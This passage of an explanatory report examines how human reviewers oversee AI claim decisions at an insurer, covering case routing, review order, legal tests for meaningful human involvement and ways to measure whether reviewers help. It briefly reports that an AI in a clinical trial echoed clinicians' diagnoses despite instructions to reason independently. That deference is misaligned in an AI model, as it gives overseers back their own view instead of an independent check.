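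The participants had no private information about the statements, but a handler who remembers a phone call has some about a claim. The insurer should therefore estimate V for its own staff. It can group past claims by the AI's confidence and compare the handlers' accuracy with the AI's in each group. If handlers get 75% right where the AI gets 60%, they should decide those claims. If they get 94% right where the AI gets 97%, they should leave the AI's proposals unchanged unless they know something that isn't in the file.

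Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure helps little if people find those cases hard too. This partly explains why routing by confidence gained so little for Xu and colleagues, who raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. They tested the routing on 952 of their 1,886 questions, and a gain this small could easily be chance. The AI kept 93% to 99% of the questions because people were usually less accurate.

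The AI's confidence gave some indication of where it would make errors. According to the researchers, the 122 questions in a low-confidence group made up 13% of the test but accounted for about 26% of the AI's errors. But people did worse than the AI on those questions, and seeing its two most likely answers only raised their performance to the AI's level. They tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

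The AI in those tests, GPT-5-mini, is well behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages don't apply to the insurer. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be even harder for a person to spot.

Routing cases by type may work better. Xu and colleagues found that people did well on factual questions that a single search could answer, while the AI was better at combining several facts. In one test of deception, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone and the AI noticed technical threats. The AI's confidence did not predict its errors in the deception tests. The insurer could similarly send a claim to a handler whenever the claim's phone log includes a call that nobody has described in the file, however confident the AI is.

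Another option is to divide a case between the AI and people. Xu and colleagues had the AI split each difficult question into an average of nearly nine smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, though both results rest on few questions. Splitting questions did not help detect deception. When given a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening, so nobody had to judge whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A handler who confirms an invoice date and the price of a pump may likewise never consider whether the whole claim makes sense.

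### Who judges first

Once a claim goes to a handler, the insurer has to decide when she sees the AI's proposal. It can appear with the claim, after she has recorded her own judgement, or only if she asks for it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared these arrangements in an early experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

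| People's success at finding the ingredient to replace | When the AI was wrong | Over all meals |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but people given forcing still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over having them ask for the suggestion or wait for it. Over all meals, forcing was no better than showing the suggestion at once, presumably because people also rejected some correct suggestions. Forcing therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

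Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI's suggestions were wrong, people did better with the designs they trusted and liked less. The benefit was larger on average for people who enjoy demanding mental work. An insurer that lets handlers vote on the screen design may therefore end up with the one that protects them least from wrong suggestions.

What people have to think about also seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts with AI-written plans and drafts. People who received an "Assumptions" prompt overlooked errors significantly less often than people who received a "WhatIf" prompt. No other pair of prompts differed significantly on this measure.

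People who judge first still have to decide whether to change their minds when an AI disagrees. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 such disagreements, involving 27 people. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but in the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. The researchers also did this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

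In the medical trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians did not benefit from judging cases before they saw the AI's opinion. The 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases and scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two AI arrangements could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. The AI alone scored 87%, so being swayed towards its answers would usually have helped.

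The order can also affect the AI. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI in that trial often repeated the clinician's view when it answered second, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the clinician's three initial diagnoses all matched the AI's 48% of the time when the AI answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. This is another reason to keep handlers' own views in a field that the AI does not receive.

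The insurer could also keep the two judgements separate permanently. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, another person decides, also without AI advice. The researchers calculated how this would have performed on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. In all ten, it beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and one person decides, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

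The procedure works because people rarely change their minds. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first judgement, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases overall.

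For a yes-or-no question, the expected accuracy is easy to calculate if everyone errs independently. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a that of the AI. The final answer is right if at least two of the three are right, which happens with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h).

If two handlers are each right about fraud in 85% of claims and the AI is right in 90%, the procedure is right in 95.2%, assuming their mistakes are independent. But all three read the same file and will share some mistakes, so the insurer should expect lower accuracy. The procedure also needs people who are good at the task. In a test on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time, the procedure did worse in some comparisons than an AI adviser that explained its answers.

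The main drawback is that someone has to assess every case without help and a second person has to settle the disagreements, which arose in 22% to 49% of cases. The insurer might reserve this procedure for its most serious refusals. Where a handler has spoken to the customer, the insurer could ask for her judgement before showing her the AI's, so that the AI's figure doesn't lead her to discount what she knows. On other claims, showing the AI's proposal at once saves time, and the evidence for a different order is weak.

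### Spending 2,400 minutes

Suppose the insurer has 2,400 minutes of staff time a week for its 1,000 claims. The simplest plan is to have a handler check every proposal for 2.4 minutes. That isn't long enough to read most files properly, so suppose she catches 30% of the AI's 100 errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its 900 correct proposals. She then removes 30 errors and adds 18, so the insurer decides 912 claims correctly.

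The insurer could instead spend the first minute on each claim adding facts that the file lacks. If the notes work as assumed earlier, the AI then gets 922 claims right and 78 wrong. The insurer uses the other 1,400 minutes to check the 140 claims on which the AI is least certain, for ten minutes each. Suppose these claims contain half of the remaining errors, or 39. In ten minutes, the handler can read the file and perhaps phone the customer, so suppose she catches 70% of those errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the 101 correct proposals. She removes about 27 errors and adds 2, so about 947 claims end up right.

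The second plan depends on the assumptions that the notes help and that the AI's errors are concentrated among the claims it is unsure about. The table gives the number of correct decisions if one or both assumptions fail.

| | The 140 claims contain half the errors | The 140 claims contain only 14% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Notes work as expected | 947 | 927 |
| Notes add nothing | 933 | 907 |

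The plan is still better than checking every claim if one assumption fails, but not if both do. In the worst case, the handler spends 1,000 minutes on useless notes and then reads 140 claims that are no more likely than others to contain an error.

It is optimistic to assume that 14% of the claims contain half the errors. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the low-confidence questions contained about twice their proportional share of the errors. If the same held at the insurer and the notes worked, the 140 claims would contain about 22 of the 78 errors, and the insurer would decide about 935 claims correctly. If the notes added nothing, the 140 claims would need to contain at least 21 of the 100 errors for the plan to match checking every claim. The insurer can check how concentrated the errors are by ranking old claims by the AI's confidence and counting the errors in the lowest 14%.

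The notes have to come before the routing because an AI that lacks a decisive fact may be confidently wrong. A claim like the one for the burst pipe then won't be among the 140. Handlers don't need a full minute for every claim. Someone who has never dealt with the customer can click "nothing to add" in a few seconds, which leaves more time for claims with a history.

Both plans count every error equally, which conflicts with the rule that a person should approve each refusal and large payment before it takes effect. If there are 150 of those a week, reviewing them for just over nine minutes each would use up the 1,400 minutes and leave no time for uncertain claims of other kinds. The insurer could compromise by spending less time on the cases where the AI is confident. If there are 100 of those among the 150, four minutes on each would leave 1,000 minutes, enough for ten-minute reviews of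 the other 50 and of 50 uncertain claims that would otherwise go out unchecked.

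## Meeting legal requirements for human involvement

Under the plan that combines notes with routing, handlers review 140 claims a week, and the AI's proposed decisions on the other 860 go out unchanged. That may be the best use of the handlers' time, but the law limits what a company can decide about people without human involvement. The rules differ between the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom and California, and none divides the person's work into the four roles.

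### Decisions that nobody has weighed

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out that a company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are stricter for health data, so an insurer has less freedom to automate decisions on injury claims than on claims for broken windows.

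A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by adding a person to the process. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that the person's involvement must be meaningful, and a reviewer who passes on every score without examining it does not meet that standard.

Breaches can lead to large fines. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from October 2026, concerns drivers whose accounts Uber's software deactivated for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings. The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed.

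### When a score is already a decision

A company may come under Article 22 even if another company makes the final decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant known as OQ, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

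The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the restriction applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

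Otherwise, applicants would have little protection. They would have to ask the lender how the agency calculated the score, and the lender usually doesn't know.

If the insurer buys a fraud score from another company and its handlers refuse nearly every claim that scores above 80, the supplier may be making automated decisions about the insurer's customers, even though a handler signs each refusal. The Court did not set a percentage of refusals above which this applies. The insurer can count how often handlers pay claims with high scores, but a low number doesn't show whether they simply followed the score or investigated each claim and found that the score was right, so the insurer also needs to record what they looked at.

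In 2025 the Court added, in case C-203/22, that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. A company that considers these a trade secret must make that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. A customer who is told that the AI treated her house as empty, and not just that her claim "did not meet the criteria", knows which fact to send.

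The existing Article 22 still applies, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn it into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Companies could then automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could make it. The EU's data protection bodies want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the Commission's change. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

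### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current official text, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design those the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

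These requirements mostly concern what the overseer is able to do, so a provider could meet them with a system whose overseer never overrides anything. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this for police and border authorities.

Article 14 also places its duties on the provider, which does not decide how many cases an overseer has to review in an hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. Article 26 partly addresses the organisation that uses the system, by requiring it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

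These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that received the member states' final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so an AI that settles household claims is probably not high-risk, though Article 22 can still apply to it.

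### The tests in the United Kingdom and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system. Companies may now generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

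A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists what this involvement requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
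- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

A person should check every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering data for it to process doesn't count as human involvement.

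A handler's note that the customer's son was living in the house may determine the outcome of a claim, but the decision is still solely automated if nobody reviews what the AI does with the note. The insurer therefore can't rely on the notes to take the other 860 claims outside the UK rules, however much they improve accuracy. For any of those decisions that are significant, it needs either a proper review or the safeguards.

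California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on loans and jobs. According to the law firm Kegler Brown's summary of the test for human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A loan officer who understands a credit score but looks at nothing else would therefore fail the test.

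A business that fails the test must notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and let them see information about its use. The CPPA, California's privacy agency, limited the rules to decisions without human involvement because it considers those decisions riskier. A business that lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer may be exempt from some of the duties, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

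| Rule | Verifying | Modifying | Supplying context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must weigh the decision, or it counts as solely automated | She needs the authority to change it | After an automated decision based on a contract or consent, the person affected can express a point of view |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer must be able to interpret the output; two people must confirm a remote biometric match | She must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output | Not required |
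| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A person must assess each decision before it takes effect, or it counts as solely automated | She needs the authority to alter it | After an automated decision, the person affected can add information that the company missed |
| California | The reviewer must analyse the output with other relevant information | She needs the authority to make or change the decision | An appeal gives the person affected a chance to explain what the system missed |

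None of these rules requires selecting. Choosing from the AI's list could probably count as meaningful involvement if the handler studies the file and can decide on something that isn't listed. Two designs that worked well in experiments, strict conformal lists and caps on overrides, conflict with the need to be able to decide on something else. A handler whose list lacks the right payout, or who has used up her overrides, has no authority to correct the decision, so the insurer would need to let her pass the claim to a colleague who has it.

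### A refusal that someone only approves

Many organisations think a person is making a decision that the law treats as solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, found that most of the employers it engaged with believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated ones. In one of its examples, a manager sees each job candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. Although she was trained to review all the scores, she concentrates on the green candidates and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

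The insurer could handle the burst-pipe claim in the same way. The AI proposes refusing it because the house was empty, and the handler clicks "approve" after six seconds without opening the file. She has the training and the authority to stop the refusal, but she has not assessed it or considered the data behind it. In the UK, the decision would probably count as solely automated.

Under *Article 22C Safeguards for automated decision-making*, the insurer must then give the customer information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that making representations includes producing information that the company may have missed. The customer can therefore supply the context that her son has lived in the house since March. The human reviewer should consider both this information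 and the original data, and must be able to change the outcome. The insurer normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

In the EU, the insurer would also have to show that an exception in Article 22 allowed the automated refusal. It is unlikely to have prepared for that if it believed the handler's click meant the article did not apply.

Now suppose the handler spends ten minutes on the file, finds no sign that anyone was living there and approves the refusal. Her review would probably pass the UK test, but the decision is just as wrong as before. The customer would also lose the safeguards in Article 22C, which apply only to solely automated decisions, and may have to rely on the insurer's ordinary complaints procedure. The insurer should invite customers to correct the facts before refusing any claim, whether or not a handler has reviewed it.

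### Who gets the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do more harm than good. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect, because they miss the algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. The policies still make a flawed algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

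The legal tests give companies another reason to add a human reviewer, even one who achieves little. The law firm Littler suggests that employers consider changing their processes to avoid California's rules, and notes that the rules don't apply if human review is adequate. The review has to be genuine, but none of the tests requires evidence that the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

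Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. An insurer has no equivalent public process, but it could require the same evidence before introducing a review step.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand with confusing information. The pilots did make mistakes, but many accounts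 emphasised those mistakes over the automation that had left them with little practice at flying manually.

An insurance claims handler with six seconds per claim has her name on the refusal, but someone else chose the AI, set the workload and decided what appears on her screen. The ICO advises companies to keep a record of how the person was involved. If that record contains only her name and the word "approved", it mainly helps the insurer to blame her. It should also show what evidence she saw, how long she had and how many other claims she reviewed that day.

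### Reasons that accuracy does not measure

Green's argument is weaker if people are involved for reasons other than catching errors. Rijo notes that in 1978 France barred its courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing. Research had favoured formulas over human judgement since Meehl's 1954 book, so accuracy alone would hardly have justified the ban.

Another reason to involve a person is dignity. A family that loses its kitchen in a fire may reasonably expect someone to consider its circumstances before the insurer refuses to pay, even if the AI would have reached the same decision. Contestability is also a reason, because a customer with a new fact needs someone who will listen and can change the result. A third is accountability, since someone should be able to explain the insurer's reasons and answer for them.

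These reasons don't justify the six-second click, which gives the customer no consideration, no hearing and no real explanation. They also support different arrangements. To make decisions contestable, the insurer needs a good appeal process more than a handler who approves every payment in advance. The manager who decided how to use the AI should probably be the person accountable, because she controls far more of the outcome than the handler does. Dignity is the best reason to have a person consider a serious refusal before the insurer sends the letter.

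That review may still lower accuracy, but the insurer can bear the cost of handlers' mistaken interventions itself. If handlers review only refusals and can only issue them or pay the claim, their interventions don't deprive any customer of a payment the AI had proposed.

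## Testing whether the person improves the decision

A handler's review of refusals may raise or lower the insurer's accuracy, so the insurer has to measure the effect. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can show that the handler has the authority to stop a refusal, but the insurer has to compare results with and without her to learn whether she stops the right ones.

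### Comparing three arrangements

The basic test compares the handler alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same kind of claim.

1. The insurer draws claims at random from its ordinary work, because the claims that people remember or complain about are not typical.
2. The AI makes a proposal on every claim, and the system saves it before anyone sees it. This gives the result for the AI alone.
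3. A random half of the claims go to handlers who see the proposal and act in the role the insurer has planned for them. Handlers decide the other half without the AI.
4. A panel of experienced staff works out the right decision on each claim. They can phone the customer or inspect the damage, but they don't see what the AI proposed or what the handler decided.
5. The insurer counts wrong refusals and wrong payments separately.

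The panel matters because many convenient measures of success depend on the AI's recommendation. If the insurer treated every decision without a complaint as correct, it would count a wrong refusal as correct whenever the customer gave up. A panel that saw the AI's proposal could anchor on it and make the AI look better than it is.

Suppose the test gives these results per 1,000 claims:

| Who decides | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Correct decisions |
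|---|---|---|---|
| Handler alone | 50 | 80 | 870 |
| AI alone | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| Handler with AI | 35 | 50 | 915 |

The combination does best overall. It makes 25 fewer wrong refusals than the AI alone, but 10 more wrong payments. The insurer would probably accept that, but if it compared only the totals, it would not know that wrong payments had increased.

A gain of 15 claims per 1,000 is hard to distinguish from chance. If, for every 1,000 claims, the handler corrects 60 of the AI's decisions and wrongly overturns 45, the insurer needs about 3,700 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold. To compare the AI alone with the handler and AI together, the panel only has to examine the roughly 390 claims on which the handler changed the AI's decision, because the two decisions are the same on the rest.

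### What earlier comparisons found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people performed alone, AI performed alone and the two performed together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23).

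In decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of -0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text, they did better, with an effect size of 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combinations gained 0.46 where people did better and lost 0.54 where the AI did. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are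 also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse newer experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the second difference to −0.20.

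Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person added anything. A person and an AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

The earlier gain in creation tasks may not last as models improve. In Merali's trial, people using the strongest models handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

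Evidence from medicine is still limited. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Two measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined result was compatible with anything from a large loss to a large gain. In studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and clinicians with AI, clinicians with AI did not always beat the AI alone. The experiments vary too widely for an insurer to predict its own result from their averages.

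### Why the override rate says little

Many organisations judge oversight by how often reviewers override the AI, because they already have the figure. With e as the AI's error rate, s as the catch rate and f as the false rejection rate, the override rate is

e·s + (1 − e)·f.

The override rate doesn't show how many errors handlers miss. If they override 10 of 1,000 proposals, the rate is 1% whether the AI made 10 errors and they caught them all, or it made 100 and they missed 90.

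A high correction rate is no more informative, since handlers may be replacing correct decisions with wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at correction rates together with the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and a close review of individual cases.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. It takes two numbers to measure, because handlers with the same accuracy can behave very differently:

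| Per 1,000 claims, with 100 AI errors | Handler A | Handler B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 20 |
| Correct proposals spoiled | 45 | 5 |
| Overrides | 105 | 25 |
| Correct decisions | 915 | 915 |

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) analyses such differences with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell right from wrong outputs from how much evidence they require before they object. The measure of the first is

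d′ = z(s) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Handler A has a d′ of about 1.9 and handler B about 1.7, so they are almost equally good at telling errors from correct proposals. Handler B just needs much more evidence before she stops one. Training her to recognise errors would miss the main difference between them. If missed errors do more harm than needless rejections, the insurer should first tell her to object sooner.

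If handlers also record their own view first, the insurer can count how often they rightly switch to the AI's answer and how often they rightly keep their own.

### When some outcomes stay hidden

A panel can usually establish whether a policy covers a burst pipe, but some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. If a judge requires the accused to deposit cash bail before going free, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The insurer has the same problem with fraud, because it learns whether a customer lied only if it investigates.

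Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, found a way to compare arrangements despite the missing outcomes. The court shows the judge the algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. In an invented example with 2,000 cases, the results might be:

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
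|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 150 | 140 |
| Released, not arrested again | 450 | 480 |
| Cash bail, so nobody knows | 400 | 380 |

With the recommendation, the judge released 10 fewer people who were then arrested again. The number of unnecessary bail decisions is unknown in both groups, but the court assigned the cases at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the recommendation, the judge released 30 more of these people, and so must have demanded bail unnecessarily from 30 fewer. Altogether, the recommendation prevented 40 errors.

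The algorithm alone is harder to assess because it never decided a case. Where the judge released someone, the data show whether the algorithm's choice would have been right. But suppose the algorithm would have released 50 people whom the judge did not. On these cases, the algorithm makes 50 fewer errors than the judge if none of them would have been arrested again, and 50 more if all of them would have been. The method therefore gives a range, which is narrower the more often the judge and the algorithm agree.

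The comparison depends on four assumptions:

- Whether the judge sees the recommendation must be random, or depend only on recorded facts about the case.
- Every kind of case must have some chance of being in either group.
- Seeing the recommendation may affect what the accused does only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told the accused about a high risk score and the warning changed their behaviour.
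- A recommendation in one case must not affect decisions in others. Claims handlers who see an AI's proposals on half their claims may learn from them and decide the other half differently, so the insurer might have to randomise by handler.

The method also scores each decision only by what would have happened after a release, so it leaves out whether bail would have prevented the crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores people on their age and criminal history. Judges who did not see its recommendation disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often they were wrong about who would commit a new crime. Following the algorithm alone would have led to unnecessary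 bail more often than the judges' decisions did. These are interim trial results.

Which arrangement is better depends on how harmful each error is. The data favoured judges over the algorithm if an unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release that led to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better.

With the same data, researchers can test an AI that the court never used, as long as they can compute its recommendations afterwards. Llama 3, now an old language model, was also harsher than the judges. An insurer could assess a new model this way before letting it decide claims.

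If a recommendation makes no difference to judges' accuracy, it may have added no new information, or the judges may have used it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses the benefit of AI help as the value of the information it adds, minus the loss from using that information imperfectly. A trial of accuracy measures only the net effect, so a different kind of test is needed to find out what information the judges and the AI each have.

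### Whether the person knows something the AI does not

Suppose an algorithm receives identical data about two claims. A handler pays one and refuses the other, and later evidence shows that she was right both times. She may have used information that the algorithm didn't have, or she may have been lucky. If she decides many such pairs correctly, luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test pairs cases with the same recorded facts, randomly swaps the expert's decisions within pairs, and checks how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones. If the expert has no information beyond those facts, swapping should make no systematic difference.

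One study tried this test on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decide whether to admit these patients, and a standard risk score based on nine facts can help. The score leaves out some things a doctor can ask about, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

Among 500 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 21 pairs, removed them in 2, and left the number unchanged in the rest. If the doctors had known only the nine facts, a swap that changed the number of errors would have been equally likely to raise or lower it, and the chance of at least 21 increases in 23 such pairs would be about 1 in 30,000.

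The doctors were nevertheless less accurate than the simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1. The rule would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have missed hardly any more of those who needed care. An organisation that compared only accuracy might have replaced the doctors and lost the information they had. It could instead try adding that information to the score.

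The test assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, as it would if admission prevented a death. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, but because their actions are meant to change how students do, a link between action and outcome is weaker evidence of expertise. The test also needs near-identical cases, and no two claim files that a language model reads will be the same.

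*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups cases that a chosen set of algorithms can't tell apart, so the cases don't need to be identical. Within such a group, the algorithms' predictions have almost no relation to the outcome. If the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome there, it adds information that the algorithms' predictions lack.

For example, suppose the insurer collects 100 claims that its AI gave a 70% chance of deserving payment, and 70 of them did deserve it. Handlers had recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

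| Handler's judgement | Claims | Payment was right |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70 | 60 (86%) |
| Refuse | 30 | 10 (33%) |

If the handlers had nothing to add, both percentages would be close to 70%. The covariance, a measure of how far the judgement and the outcome vary together, is 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.11. Alur and colleagues prove that using the expert's judgement within such a group reduces the mean squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Here, four times the square is 0.048. Replacing the AI's 70% with 86% or 33%, depending on the handler's judgement, reduces the error from 0.21 to about 0.15. The insurer should confirm the gain on new claims, because it chose those percentages to fit the old ones.

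This example tests the handlers against one AI, and a better model might find the same information in the file. The result also doesn't show whether the handlers remembered a phone call or read the file more carefully. The method also works on free text, so the insurer could use it to test whether handlers' notes predict the right decision among claims that look alike to the AI.

In a test on 500 chest X-rays, radiologists were no better on average than eight algorithms at recognising a collapsed lung. But among the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms marked as positive, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those who did not have the condition, while missing 16% of those who did. The answers were judged against the majority view of five other radiologists, who may make some of the same mistakes as the one tested, so the advantage could be smaller than it looks.

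### Planting errors

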